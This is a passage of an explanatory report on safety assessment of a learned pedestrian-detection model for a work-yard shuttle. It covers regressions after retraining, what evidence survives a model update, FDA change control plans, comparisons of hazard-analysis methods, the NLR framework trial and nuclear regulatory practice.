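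The three families of method address different parts of the problem. Hazard analysis can identify fog as a relevant condition at TRL 2, before any images exist, but it does not show how often fog occurs or how badly the model will perform in it. AMLAS requires the team to turn the identified conditions into data requirements and justify them, so a reviewer can ask why there are only 40 images of fog. Statistical methods then weight the test results by the operational profile. If nobody identifies fog at the start, the data requirements can look complete and the statistics precise even though both omit it.

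### Who has to supply the missing knowledge

Other people already have much of the information the shuttle's developers lack. The site operator knows the shift times, the delivery schedule and where people take short cuts. A weather service knows how many mornings are foggy. The camera's manufacturer knows the light level at which images become too grainy to use, and whoever supplied a pretrained model should know what was in its training data. Patel and Jung likewise expect the vehicle manufacturer, not the detector's supplier, to provide the frequency of each condition.

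Knowledge of the deployment location can be valuable even without new recordings. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, trained a driving policy on human driving in Boston and tested it on simulated traffic in Singapore, where it reached its goal in 42 percent of scenarios. After it practised in a simulator built from Singapore's lane map, speed limits and traffic density, its success rate rose to more than 90 percent. The policy received the positions of nearby vehicles directly, so this result applies to driving decisions but not to camera perception.

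To simulate how a new location looks, a team needs at least some pictures of it. *CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used unlabelled video from Boston to generate Boston-style training images for a detector that had real training data only from Singapore. The detector's mean average precision in Boston rose from 10.2 to 13.1 out of 100, which is still a poor score. If the video from the new city shows only clear days, the generator also has no local example of fog to copy.

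Of these people, only the site operator can warn the developers about changes before they happen. The safety case should therefore make it a condition of use that the operator tells the developers before introducing a night shift, new lighting or different work clothes, and that the shuttle stays parked until they have tested the camera model under the new conditions.

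## Model updates: which parts of an assessment survive retraining?

If the site adds a night shift, the developers will probably retrain the camera model on images taken at night. Their earlier test results will then be for a model the shuttle no longer uses. Much of the rest of the assessment may still apply, because retraining doesn't change the brakes or the yard.

### How models change

In a planned update, the team has an assessed version and decides in advance what to change, for example by adding images of snow. During development, the team may retrain every week and change the data, settings and design together, long before anyone has fully assessed a version. The base model can also change, because many teams start from a network that another company trained. National Law Review's *Generative AI Is Coming to Medical Devices* notes that a supplier may update its technology after a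 medical device is released. Some systems also keep learning in operation, so their behaviour changes without a new release.

Adelard expects any change to the data, the model or the training process to introduce new errors as well as remove old ones. The new errors may have no apparent connection with the change. Even reordering the same training data can significantly affect the result.

### Why a better average can hide new failures

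Suppose the team has recorded 10,000 test encounters and runs both the old and the new camera model on them. The old model misses 57 people and the new one misses 40:

| Condition | Encounters | Missed by old model | Of these, now detected | Newly missed | Missed by new model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 7,000 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Dusk | 2,000 | 20 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| Rain | 1,000 | 30 | 22 | 2 | 10 |
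| **All** | 10,000 | 57 | 42 | 25 | 40 |

The new model misses 40 people, 25 of whom the old model detected. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) calls such cases negative flips and found some in every image classifier update it measured. Most of the flips here are at dusk, where the new model is worse than the old one, although it detects more people overall. Even the overall improvement is uncertain. The models disagree about 67 people, and two equally good models would split those at least as unevenly as 42 to 25 about 5 percent of the time.

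New misses can also weaken a backup. In the earlier Bayesian network, about 6 people in 10,000 were missed by both the old camera model and the second sensor. If the second sensor also misses 10 of the 40 people the new model misses, the shuttle overlooks more people than before, even though its camera model has improved.

### Measured regressions

Rickesh, Vinodh and Kamath (2026), in *Answer Correction with Verifiable Rewards*, trained a model from Google's Gemma family further on questions about driving scenes, rewarding correct answers. On 5,519 test questions, the number of correct answers rose from 4,072 to 4,163, but 124 answers went from right to wrong. The largest gain was in routine perception and prediction, from 459 to 500 correct out of 691. In safety-critical prediction, such as whether a pedestrian will cross, the number of correct answers fell from 542 to 530 out of 659. Rickesh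 and colleagues blame a reward that weighted every question equally, and propose giving safety-critical questions more weight, but they did not test this. The net loss of 12 answers, in one of 13 categories, could also be partly due to chance.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open language models. When Qwen3 replaced Qwen2.5, accuracy on a multiple-choice test called MMLU-Pro rose by 2.1 percentage points, but the new model missed 365 of the 1,245 questions the old model had answered correctly. Across five updates and six tests, the new models missed between 2.6 and 55 percent of the questions the old models had answered correctly. These rates are a poor guide to the shuttle, because the old models probably got some of those questions right by luck.

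The new failures were hard to predict from the old model's confidence. On MMLU-Pro, they were mostly questions on which the old model had low confidence, but on HumanEval, a programming test, its confidence predicted them little better than chance. So a team cannot safely retest only the cases on which the old model had low confidence. Sheng and Lu also tried sending the 10 percent of inputs that looked riskiest back to the old model. This clearly improved accuracy in only one of the three cases they reported.

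An update can make a system perform worse even if the new model is as accurate as the old one. *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) replaced the perception model in a simulated car but kept the driving policy, the part that chooses the car's actions. The two perception models had the same design, the same training data and nearly the same accuracy, and differed only in the random values from which training started. The driving score fell from 98.6 to 34.9 because the policy depended on the first model's internal representation of the scene. Adding a small layer that converted one representation into the other restored the score to 98.5.

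Those driving tests covered only one traffic scenario, a right turn into dense traffic. The shuttle is also less vulnerable to this problem because its camera model sends the brake controller a defined signal rather than internal values. This is a good reason to keep that interface if someone proposes a single network for both perception and driving.

Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*, studied image classifiers that learn additional categories. In one update, the error rate on the original categories fell from 25.6 to 22.3 percent, yet 6.1 percent of the test images went from right to wrong. They developed a training method that preserves more of the old model's correct answers. In another update, it cut these new errors from 14.0 to 9.3 percent of test images, so models trained this way still need retesting.

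*Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020), a set of technical notes from a project on self-driving vehicles, reports an older measurement. Retraining a network that detects malicious internet traffic raised its accuracy from 97.7 to 99 percent, but the new version made 784 errors on the 170,603 test items that the old version had not made. These were nearly half of the new version's errors. According to the notes, a retrained camera network might similarly stop compensating for a weakness in lidar, as in the example of the shuttle's second sensor, although the project did not study whether this happens.

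### What remains valid

For the shuttle, a routine retraining with the same camera, site and use would affect the assessment roughly like this:

| Product of the assessment | After retraining | When to reopen it |
|---|---|---|
| System hazards | Valid | The use or site changes, or tests reveal a new kind of error |
| STPA control constraints | Valid | The model's role, outputs or timing change |
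| FMEA rows on hardware | Valid | The hardware changes |
| FMEA rows on data and training | Need review | Every time |
| Fault tree | Structure valid, miss probabilities not | Every time, for the probabilities |
| Safety case claims about the model | Open again | Every time |
| Operational profile | Valid | People use the yard differently |
| Test statistics | Lapse | Every time, unless the team can justify a link between versions |

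The rule that the brake controller must not release the brakes while a person is in the path is valid for any camera model, because it doesn't refer to one. A new model's effect on timing is easier to overlook. If a larger and more accurate model takes half a second longer to process an image, the shuttle's stopping distance at 10 km/h grows from 2.7 to 4.1 metres. The model detects a standing person at 4 metres, so the shuttle would no longer stop in time.

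In the FMEA, the row for a frozen camera image doesn't change, but the rows on labelling need new scores if a new contractor labelled the night images. In the safety case, the claim that the model detects people from 4 metres needs to be reassessed, while the claim about the bumper sensor has the same support as before. Adelard adds that a team may have to repeat its hazard analysis if retesting reveals new errors. For example, if the new model sometimes mistakes a person carrying a ladder for a fence, the team should ask what else workers carry.

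### What a link between versions would have to show

Retraining resets the count of failure-free tests to zero. To carry over the old results, the team would have to limit how often the new model misses people whom the old one detected. This is because the new model's miss rate can be no higher than the old model's miss rate plus the rate of these added misses.

Reusing the old model's result can take more testing than assessing the retrained model from scratch. Suppose the team has shown that the old model misses at most 1 percent of people and wants to conclude that the new one misses at most 1.1 percent. It must then show that the new model misses a person the old one detected in at most 0.1 percent of encounters. At 95 percent confidence, this takes 2,995 encounters without such a miss. Testing the new model directly against the 1.1 percent limit at the same confidence takes only 271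 encounters without any miss.

Linking earlier evidence to an updated model is worthwhile when the change limits what can go wrong. For example, if the team only lowers the confidence score at which the model reports a person, the model will still report everyone it reported before. The evidence about misses therefore remains valid, but the evidence about false alarms does not, because the model may now report people who aren't there. After retraining, the model may also miss people it previously reported, so even the evidence about misses may no longer hold.

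The team can save more effort by keeping the recordings from its tests and replaying them to each new model. For a replay to count as evidence, three things must be true:

- The camera and the conditions in the yard are still the same.
- Nobody has used the recordings to train or adjust the new model.
- The result doesn't depend on how people react to the shuttle, since a person in a recording cannot respond to earlier or later braking.

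Frequent retraining also makes a lucky pass more likely. If ten versions each miss 1 percent of people, and the team runs the 299-encounter test on each version with a separate set of encounters, the chance that at least one passes is 40 percent. The team should therefore choose a version first and then test it on encounters it has not used before.

### Procedures for managing change

When conventional software changes, engineers normally do a change-impact analysis, in which they trace what the change could affect and repeat only the relevant tests. With a learned component, they can still use this analysis to sort the assessment as in the table above, but not to select a few tests of the model. Adelard thinks the trained model will probably need complete revalidation after any change to the training inputs. To know when those inputs have changed, the team needs a record of the exact data,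 algorithm, training process and model for each version.

Bloomfield and colleagues provide a safety case template for systems that change over time. It has three main claims:

1. The changes that the stakeholders have agreed are adequate.
2. The team will implement the changes adequately and deploy them correctly.
3. The organisation's arrangements for handling change are adequate, including arrangements for changes that nobody planned.

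The template treats changes to learned components separately from other changes and lists likely defeaters with possible remedies. For example, if the team cannot trace a model change back to a requirement, it can compensate with more testing. If it cannot determine the full effect of a change, it can release the new version to a few vehicles first. Several versions may then be in use at once, so the team must also check that they interact safely. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that not updating can be riskier, for example when the current version has a critical flaw.

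Bloomfield and colleagues expect regression tests to show that a retrained model performs as well as the old one. If the team compared only total misses, the shuttle's new model would pass, with 40 misses against the old model's 57. The team should therefore set separate limits for misses in each condition, for new misses, and for people whom both sensors miss. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that retesting may not remove every doubt, and in their worked example the defeater about retesting remains open.

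A dynamic safety case also connects claims to data the team keeps collecting. The shuttle's case assumes that only trained workers enter the yard. If the gate log shows a courier walking in, the software that holds the case could reopen every claim that depends on this assumption. At TRL 4 there are no operating data, but the team could connect the case to its test system, so that each retraining automatically reopens the claims about the camera model until the new results arrive. This keeps the case up to date only on what the team measures, and a log of detections, for example, does not include the people the model missed.

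### Predetermined change control plans

In the United States, makers of AI-enabled medical devices can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve future changes along with the device by submitting a predetermined change control plan. The plan sets out the planned changes, the method for developing, validating and implementing them, and an assessment of their impact (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). After clearance or approval, the manufacturer can make the covered changes without a new marketing application (Brown and Szewczyk, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, 2025), though some other changes still require one.

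According to King & Spalding's *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, FDA finalized its April 2023 draft guidance on predetermined change control plans in 2024 and issued a separate draft that August extending the idea to devices without AI. The current version is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*, issued in August 2025.

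The rules for replaced base models are less settled. In August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that manufacturers may need to monitor the underlying foundation model as well as their own. The discussion paper is not policy, and its comment period ended on 19 October. Until there are firmer rules, a developer can at least require its supplier to keep the old version available and give notice of a new one.

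The shuttle's developers could use the same format for their own decisions, although the shuttle is not a medical device. The planned modification might be retraining on new images from the site, with the same camera, network design and outputs. The method would specify the test recordings and the limits on misses in each condition. Writing these limits before training the new model would prevent the team from choosing limits that the model happens to meet. The impact assessment would cover, for example, whether adding images of dusk could cause more false braking in daylight. A new camera or a night shift would be outside the plan and require a fuller assessment.

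### Systems that keep learning

None of this works well for a model that learns in operation. Suppose the shuttle's camera model updated itself every night. At 10,000 encounters a year, each version would encounter about 27 people before the next one replaced it. Even if it missed none of them, the team could rule out only miss rates above about 10 percent.

Adelard mostly leaves continuously learning systems out of its assessment for the nuclear regulator. To justify one, a developer would have to show that every possible change in its behaviour is safe, which Adelard considers infeasible in most cases. Adelard would limit continuous learning to applications that can tolerate any future behaviour of the AI component. The shuttle can still benefit from experience if its developers use recordings of what it encounters to train a new version, which they test before release.

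### The cost of keeping up

Suppose the team retrains every week. The staged tests below take two minutes per encounter, as before, and the recordings last five seconds each. The times for the other rows are assumptions for this small system:

| Work after each retraining | Time |
|---|---|
| Compare the model's outputs and timing with the STPA | 1 hour |
| Review the FMEA rows on data and training | Half a day |
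| Reopen and update claims in the safety case | Half a day |
| Replay 10,000 recorded encounters | 14 hours of computing |
| Stage 299 encounters, for a bound of 1 in 100 | 10 hours |
| Stage 29,956 encounters, for a bound of 1 in 10,000 | 125 working days |

The team can do the reviews and the replay every week. It could stage 299 encounters before each gated review. The longest test makes sense only for a version that the team intends to release.

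## What comparisons of the methods have found, and which methods fit early stages

A team that has to repeat parts of its assessment after every retraining needs to know which methods are worth the effort. Researchers have compared methods by applying two of them to the same system, by asking experts to rate them, and by trying a set of methods on one project. Few of the results concern learned components.

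### What a comparison should measure

Six criteria matter most for an early assessment:

| Criterion | Question for the shuttle's team |
|---|---|
| Hazards found | How many real hazards did the method reveal, and how many irrelevant entries came with them? |
| Input needed | Is a diagram enough, or does the method need a trained model? |
| Agreement between analysts | Would another team get the same result? |
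| Treatment of uncertainty | Does the result show which parts are guesses? |
| Effort | How many days does it take, including training? |
| Usefulness for the decision due | Could the result change the design or delay the next stage? |

Counting the hazards that one method finds and another misses can mislead, so a fair comparison needs several teams for each method. Suppose one team analyses the shuttle with HAZOP and another uses STPA. Each lists 20 real hazards, and 12 are on both lists, so each team found 8 hazards that the other missed. If two HAZOP teams would also have had only 12 hazards in common, the difference may come from the people rather than the methods.

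ICAO expects different users of any risk management method to reach different conclusions, and suggests that agreement may be a sign of groupthink. The warning is fair for lists of hazards, since two teams may agree only because both forgot the crouching worker. Disagreement about scores is a bigger problem. If one team gives the missed pedestrian an RPN of 160 and another gives it 560, the company needs to know why before deciding what to fix first.

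### Two methods on one system

*Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods* (Sulaman, Beer and colleagues, 2017) applied both methods to a car's forward collision avoidance system, which warns the driver of an obstacle and brakes if the driver does not respond. One researcher had already analysed the system with STPA. That analysis, reported in *Hazard Analysis Using STPA* (Sulaman et al.), found 14 inadequate control commands or events and took a moderate amount of work. A second researcher then carried out an FMEA using the same documents, without reviewing the STPA results. The researchers estimated afterwards that the two analyses had taken about the same time, but they did not measure it.

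Sulaman and colleagues sorted the hazards into five types: component interactions, software errors, human errors, component errors and system errors. STPA's developers had claimed that it finds more hazards of the first three types. Sulaman's team concluded that the two methods gave similar results overall.

This may be partly because the second researcher used FMEA broadly. His table went well beyond broken parts to include software defects, interface errors and even an attacker pretending to be a measuring device. An experienced analyst may therefore be able to include in an FMEA much of what STPA is designed to reveal. But only one analyst used each method, so differences in the results could be due to the analysts rather than the methods.

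Two analysts could also easily disagree on the FMEA scores. On the written scale, a detectability score of 5 means that existing checks will very probably find the cause of a failure, but the worked example uses high scores for causes that are hard to detect. For a failure to switch to manual braking, the example lists a severity of 5, an occurrence score of 4 and a 20 to 39 percent chance of detecting the cause. It lists detectability as 4, for an RPN of 80. An analyst who followed the written scale would choose 2, for an RPN of 40.

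Sulaman and colleagues point out that people involved in developing STPA had made the earlier comparisons between it and methods such as FMEA. They describe two studies that favoured STPA:

- For an unmanned cargo spacecraft, researchers using STPA identified all the causes found with traditional methods, as well as others related to software and system design.
- For a procedure that lets aircraft change altitude over the ocean, researchers using STPA identified 19 safety requirements that were missing from both official analyses.

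The results may well be correct, but a method's developers are probably among its most skilled users, so a shuttle team trying STPA for the first time should expect to find less than they did.

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) reports a larger evaluation, sponsored by the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). About 20 FAA specialists and experts from NASA, ICAO and the European and Brazilian aviation authorities learned STPA and applied it to real systems that other teams had already assessed with standard methods. They then compared their results with the accepted findings and with weaknesses that had emerged in operation, which neither group had known about during its analysis. The participants found real flaws in designs, requirements and human interactions that the other teams had overlooked.

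Hiding the outcome from the analysts is a strength, but the choice of systems probably favoured STPA. If a weakness emerges in operation after a standard assessment, that assessment has usually missed it. A test based on such cases can show what STPA adds, but not which weaknesses a standard method would find and STPA would miss.

The evaluation's main findings come from surveys of participants, not from counts of hazards. Most participants believed that STPA would identify the automation and human-factors problems of the Boeing 737 MAX more reliably than current practice, but those problems were already well known. Thomas also co-wrote the *STPA Handbook*, so he is not a neutral judge.

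In their evaluation, Thomas and Van Houdt say that a team typically needs a facilitator with years of experience leading large STPA projects, and that its success will be limited without one. They also report that people used to another method often find the change of mindset the biggest hurdle. A small company should include the cost of training and a facilitator when it compares STPA with a HAZOP that its engineers already know how to run.

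ICAO's earlier example of the aircraft smoke control system gives the clearest numbers. Standard processes captured 19 of the 43 safety constraints. Conventional work alone would have added only 8 more, at a stage when design changes are expensive, and missed the other 16.

ICAO uses the example to argue for combining the systems approach with conventional methods. The example does not justify replacing conventional methods, because ICAO doesn't say how many of the 19 constraints the systems approach would have found by itself.

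None of these results shows how well either method finds hazards that come from training. Sulaman and colleagues assumed a simple version of the object detector in their collision avoidance system, and the FAA participants only predicted that STPA would help with increasingly autonomous aircraft. An analyst who is very good at tracing commands through a smoke control system may still have no way to foresee that a camera model will learn to detect vests.

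### What experts recommend, and why they disagree

In April 2026, ICAO rated seven approaches for three types of system. A simple system, such as a clock, has few parts and behaves predictably. A complicated system, such as a jet engine, has many parts, but experts can work out how it will behave. In a complex system, such as a hospital, people and equipment adapt to one another and can produce behaviour that nobody predicted.

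| Approach | Simple system | Complicated system | Complex system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk matrix (a grid of likelihood and severity) | Useful | Depends | Limited |
| Bowtie (a diagram of the causes, barriers and consequences of one event) | Useful | Depends | Limited |
| ISO 31000 (a general guideline on managing risk) | Useful | Useful | Depends |
| SORA (a procedure for drone operations) | Useful | Depends | Depends |
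| ARMS (a way of rating aviation events and safety issues) | Useful | Useful | Depends |
| STPA | Depends | Useful | Useful |
| FRAM | Depends | Useful | Useful |

On this scale, the shuttle's brakes are a fairly simple system, the vehicle is complicated, and the yard with its workers and lorry drivers is complex, so the team might use a risk matrix for the brakes and STPA for the yard. The table does not help the team choose between STPA and FMEA, fault trees, HAZOP or a safety case, because ICAO did not rate the other four.

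These are expert ratings, not test results, and ICAO says that it cannot give reliable advice for a particular organisation. It also checked the approaches against seven principles of systems thinking, such as whether they consider feedback and external pressure. Only STPA and FRAM fully met all seven, as expected, since both are based on systems thinking.

A method rated highly for complex systems can still be unsuitable for an early stage. ICAO notes that FRAM requires detailed information about a system and works better for one already in operation than for a concept. That is a good reason to begin with STPA for the shuttle at TRL 2 and use FRAM only for the work people already do in the yard.

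The European research project SafeOPS reached a very different conclusion about the theory behind STPA. It was developing a machine-learning tool to warn air traffic controllers that an arriving aircraft will probably abandon its landing and go around for another attempt. With enough warning, a controller could avoid clearing another aircraft to take off in front of it.

Humm and Abate (2021), in *D3.1 Risk framework*, searched for a way to assess how this tool would change the risk. They started from a database of more than 800 methods and kept only models of whole systems that people already used in aviation and that the project could adapt. This excluded individual techniques such as HAZOP, FMEA and fault trees. They then rated the seven remaining models against 12 criteria, including whether a model could express risk in numbers, cover human error and fit into an existing safety management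 system:

| Model | Approach | Criteria met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | Accident templates built from barriers and fault trees | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| CATS | Event sequences, fault trees and a large Bayesian network | 11 | 0 | 1 |
| ASCOS | Event sequences and fault trees, with a focus on certification | 10 | 2 | 0 |
| TOPAZ | Agent-based simulation | 9 | 3 | 0 |
| FRAM | Variation in everyday work | 6 | 5 | 1 |
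| MARIA | Map of air traffic control functions | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| STAMP | The accident model behind STPA | 3 | 3 | 6 |

They recommended AIM, the Accident Incident Model. It has templates for 17 types of accident, so an analyst can add the new tool to an existing template and calculate how the risk changes. This is a practical advantage in air traffic control, but the shuttle's team would first have to build a model of how accidents happen in the yard without the tool.

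Some of the individual ratings are questionable. STAMP failed the criterion on misleading, incorrect or late information, although STPA, the analysis based on it, is specifically designed to find wrong and missing feedback. Humm and Abate considered STAMP better suited to investigating accidents than to assessing new technology, but participants in the FAA evaluation thought STPA would improve how safety assessments deal with human factors. The SafeOPS tool gives controllers predictions in real time, and AIM received full marks even though Humm and Abate said there was no information on how to model such predictions.

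Neither ICAO nor SafeOPS checked its ratings by having several teams analyse the same system. The ratings also depend on what each was looking for. SafeOPS wanted a number for the change in risk, which counted against STAMP, while ICAO wanted methods that consider interactions, which counted in STAMP's favour. A team at TRL 2 has no data from which to calculate such a number, so its needs on this point are closer to ICAO's.

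### The NLR framework

In July 2026, Stroeve and colleagues, most of them at the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre (NLR), proposed a framework for choosing methods as a design matures. It covers ten areas: safety, resilience, security, human factors, accountability, responsibility, liability, efficiency, effects on society, and effects on the environment. They developed it for aviation but expect it to work in other fields.

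Assessors first decide which areas to cover and which certification objectives are relevant. They also establish how much authority the AI system has, its TRL and its human readiness level, a nine-step scale of how ready the technology is for the people who will use it. They then go through a cycle of seven steps. For the shuttle, it might look like this:

1. **Set objectives, scope and criteria.** The shuttle should be no more dangerous than the vans that carry workers now.
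2. **Describe the whole system.** This includes the supervisor, the workers, the lorries and any assumptions about them.
3. **List varying conditions.** Some are ordinary, such as a slow reaction by the supervisor, and some are rare, such as a brake failure.
4. **Combine the conditions into critical scenarios.** For example, a worker crosses in the rain while the supervisor is on the telephone.
5. **Assess each area.** The team chooses suitable methods from a toolbox.
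6. **Evaluate the results together.** The team rates each area acceptable, tolerable or unacceptable. If it is too uncertain to choose, it gives the area more than one rating.
7. **Improve the assessment.** If uncertainty prevents a decision, the team gathers more data or changes its methods, then returns to step 5.

If an area is unacceptable, or too many are only tolerable, the designers change the system and stay at the same level. If the results are good enough, assumptions from the assessment become requirements for the next level. For example, if the team assumed a top speed of 10 km/h, the finished shuttle must not go faster.

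Allowing several ratings is a sensible way to deal with uncertainty. When the shuttle reaches TRL 4, its safety could be anything from acceptable to unacceptable, and a single rating would hide that range. The team can then choose its next task by how likely the task is to rule out one of the ratings.

The toolbox gives a range of readiness levels for each method. These are the most relevant ones:

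| Method | Readiness levels |
|---|---|
| Safety and security scanning (a structured questionnaire) | 1–6 |
| Agent-based simulation | 2–9 |
| Analysis of bias, uncertainty and sensitivity | 2–9 |
| FMEA | 3–6 |
| HAZOP | 3–9 |
| Analysis of responsibility, accountability and liability | 4–9 |
| Simulation with human operators | 5–9 (human readiness) |

A team need not use a method continuously just because it suits a wide range of levels. Stroeve and colleagues suggest, for instance, a HAZOP at level 4 to find critical problems, another at level 6 to check whether the designers have solved them, and a third at level 7 or 8, when procedures and training are ready.

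The ranges are judgements, so a team need not treat them as strict limits. A shuttle team can do a rough HAZOP at TRL 2 if it has a diagram of the main flows, and Stroeve and colleagues describe a preliminary HAZOP of a conceptual process. The upper limit of 6 for FMEA is harder to justify for a learned component, because the team needs to review the rows on data and training after every retraining. The toolbox does not include STPA, but Stroeve and colleagues propose adding it in future work.

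### A trial on a runway assistant

Stroeve and colleagues tried the framework on the Intelligent Sequence Assistant, a prototype for the single runway at Alicante airport in Spain. Its learned component predicts how many seconds remain before an arriving aircraft lands. The developers trained it on about 1,000 hours of simulated traffic, which included roughly 10,000 landings and 10,000 take-offs. Ordinary optimisation software uses the predictions to suggest an order for landings and take-offs, which the controller can accept or reject.

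The trial covered seven of the ten areas and used seven methods. Multiplying the reported days by the number of people gives a rough upper limit on the work:

| Method | Reported effort | Person-days |
|---|---|---|
| Safety scanning | 1 day, 2 people | 2 |
| Responsibility, accountability and liability analysis | 1 day, 2 people | 2 |
| Check against human-factors requirements | 1 day, 6 people | 6 |
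| HAZOP | 1 day, 7 people | 7 |
| Task analysis | 2 days, 4 people | 8 |
| User requirements analysis | 5 days, 10 people | 50 |
| Simulation with controllers | 90 days, 8 people | 720 |

The simulation accounts for about 90 percent of the total, so a project at TRL 3 could have the resources for most of the other methods long before it has enough for the simulation.

Some of the methods that took the least effort produced useful results. In the safety scan, one expert answered 108 questions in less than two hours. The answers showed that nobody had yet analysed how the tool would handle a fuel emergency, a hijacking or military activity. In the check against 95 human-factors requirements, the design team acknowledged that the tool did not show how uncertain its suggestions were.

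The HAZOP team, which included three controllers, considered normal use, a change of shift and an abandoned landing. It judged a false warning more serious than a missing one, because a false warning could lead to a dangerous order and would do more damage to trust in the tool. If the tool failed to detect an aircraft approaching too fast, the controller would probably still reorder the traffic, perhaps a little late. The team recommended testing whether controllers could recognise the tool's errors. It also discussed limiting changes to three aircraft at a time, so that one new sequence would not lead to a series of others.

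The HAZOP covered only what the tool displayed and how the controller responded. Without data scientists, the team did not examine data collection or the prediction model. It considered what would happen if a prediction was wrong, but not which gaps in the training data might make it wrong. The trial is therefore better evidence about assessing a learned tool in use than about finding the causes of its errors.

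In the simulation, eight controllers used the assistant one at a time, with up to 40 landings and take-offs an hour. They found it useful as an extra safety net but somewhat too cautious. They also asked for more prominent changes to the sequence, less delay and earlier explanations. Stroeve and colleagues list examples of design advice from the trial, all of which the design and management teams accepted.

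At the first design stage, roughly TRL 4, the assessors could not rule out any of the three ratings for the areas they examined. By the second stage, at TRL 5 to 6, they had ruled out "unacceptable" for safety, resilience, human factors and accountability. This looks premature for safety. Stroeve and colleagues acknowledge that a controller might overlook a wrong suggestion, which could contribute to an aircraft entering the runway at the wrong time, and nobody had yet tested how well controllers detect such errors. They also warn that the prediction model may not cope with real traffic, because its training data came from a simulator.

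They describe the ratings as illustrative and conclude that the assistant was not ready for tests in an operational environment. This was the right decision, and it shows that the framework can stop a project from moving up a level. But they did not compare the framework with another approach, so the trial does not show whether a cheaper or simpler assessment would have led to the same decision.

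The trial also left the quantitative methods untested. Stroeve and colleagues attribute this to the assistant's readiness level, but their own toolbox allows agent-based simulation from TRL 2. They also suggest simulating the assistant at its current readiness level to improve the assessment. The simulation could vary how often the assistant makes wrong suggestions and show how quickly controllers must notice them to keep the risk tolerable. The framework does not yet cover generative AI or systems that keep learning in operation.

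### How errors pass from one method to the next

Teams often use the result of one method as the input to another. In the runway trial, the task analysis produced a timeline of what the aircraft, the assistant and the controller were doing, and the HAZOP team applied its guide words to each step. Dong, Huang and colleagues, whose reliability estimates appeared earlier, describe a longer chain that ends in a safety argument. For the shuttle, it would work roughly like this:

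| Step | Result | Error that the next step could inherit |
|---|---|---|
| HAZOP | List of hazards | Nobody thought of a crouching worker |
| Division of the safety target | Highest permitted miss rate for the camera model | The calculation assumes that the two sensors miss people independently |
| Reliability estimate | Upper bound on the miss rate | The test images do not represent the yard |
| Safety argument | Claim that the shuttle is safe enough | The stated context leaves out the night shift |

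Each step can be correct and the conclusion still false. Suppose the company decides that both sensors together may miss at most 1 person in 10,000. The second sensor misses 2.9 percent of people, so a team that assumes independence would allow the camera model to miss about 0.34 percent. After 900 encounters without a miss, the team could support that limit at 95 percent confidence.

But in the earlier Bayesian network, the second sensor missed 11 percent of the people the camera model missed, because rain affected both. If that rate holds for a camera model that misses 0.34 percent of people, the two sensors together miss nearly 4 people in 10,000. The camera model has met its requirement, so a reviewer who checks only the test report will not notice that the requirement was too loose. It should have been about 0.09 percent, which takes more than 3,300 encounters without a miss to support.

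A statistical mistake can carry over into the safety argument in the same way. If the argument required an error rate below 0.5 percent, Dong and colleagues' published bound of 0.49 percent would support the claim, but the recalculated bound of 0.88 percent would not.

One remedy is to hand over the assumptions with the result. The entry for the camera model would read "at most 0.34 percent, if the second sensor misses no more than 2.9 percent of the people the camera model misses". Anyone testing the sensors could see that this condition also needs a test, ideally in the rain. The NLR framework's rule that assumptions become requirements has a similar effect, if someone has written the assumption down.

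Teams can also fail to carry out one method's recommendations when they move to the next. In the runway trial, the HAZOP team recommended simulating errors by the assistant, but after the simulation with controllers, Stroeve and colleagues still listed this as work to be done. The controllers had come out of the HAZOP more confident that they could compensate for the assistant's failures. Stroeve and colleagues recommend keeping a log of every hazard and of how well each remedy works. For the shuttle, an entry such as "controller releases the brakes in front of a crouching worker" should stay open until somebody has tested the bumper sensor with a person or a dummy at crouching height.

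## What regulators ask for before deployment

The shuttle's team can choose to keep an entry in its hazard log open, but a regulator has the power to require it. Most regulators use that power late, when a product is finished. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, which summarises a British parliamentary report, finds that the UK laws that could cover AI apply mainly at the point of deployment, and that regulators lack the power to test AI systems before release or to prevent a release.

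Developers therefore take early assessments to regulators by less formal routes. A developer can ask for talks before applying for approval. It can join a regulatory sandbox, in which regulators and companies work through a specific application together. It can also contribute to the research that regulators commission before they write rules. None of these routes results in an approved system, but a team at TRL 4 can use any of them to learn what an inspector will want to see at TRL 8.

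### Nuclear: analyse the whole system first

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) sets goals and lets operators choose how to meet them. According to ONR's *Regulatory sandboxing* (2026), an operator must show in its safety case that risks are "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Broadly, this means adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. The operator may consider risks over the plant's whole lifetime and related risks at connected plants. A robot that makes occasional mistakes could therefore be acceptable if it keeps people out of a radioactive building.

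According to Adelard's report for ONR, British nuclear practice requires the developers of a computer-based system to demonstrate excellent work at every step from specification to commissioning. It also requires independent assessors to examine whether the system is fit for its purpose. These measures give less assurance when a component is learned, because careful development cannot ensure that a model learns the right thing, and assessors can do little with a trained model except test it from outside. Adelard concludes that nobody can currently show an AI component to be as reliable as conventional software. The operator has to show instead that the rest of the system tolerates the component's errors or catches them in time, and that the benefits outweigh the remaining risk.

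This is why Adelard recommends analysing the whole system before the AI component. The whole system includes the operators, the connected equipment, and the people who supply the data and train the model. Adelard outlines four phases of work, which the shuttle's team might apply like this:

| Phase | What the team does | On the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | Draws the system's boundary in more than one place | The vehicle alone; then the vehicle, the supervisor and the contractor who labels images |
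| Modelling | Describes the system from several viewpoints | A block diagram, a control structure, a list of the supervisor's tasks, a map of suppliers |
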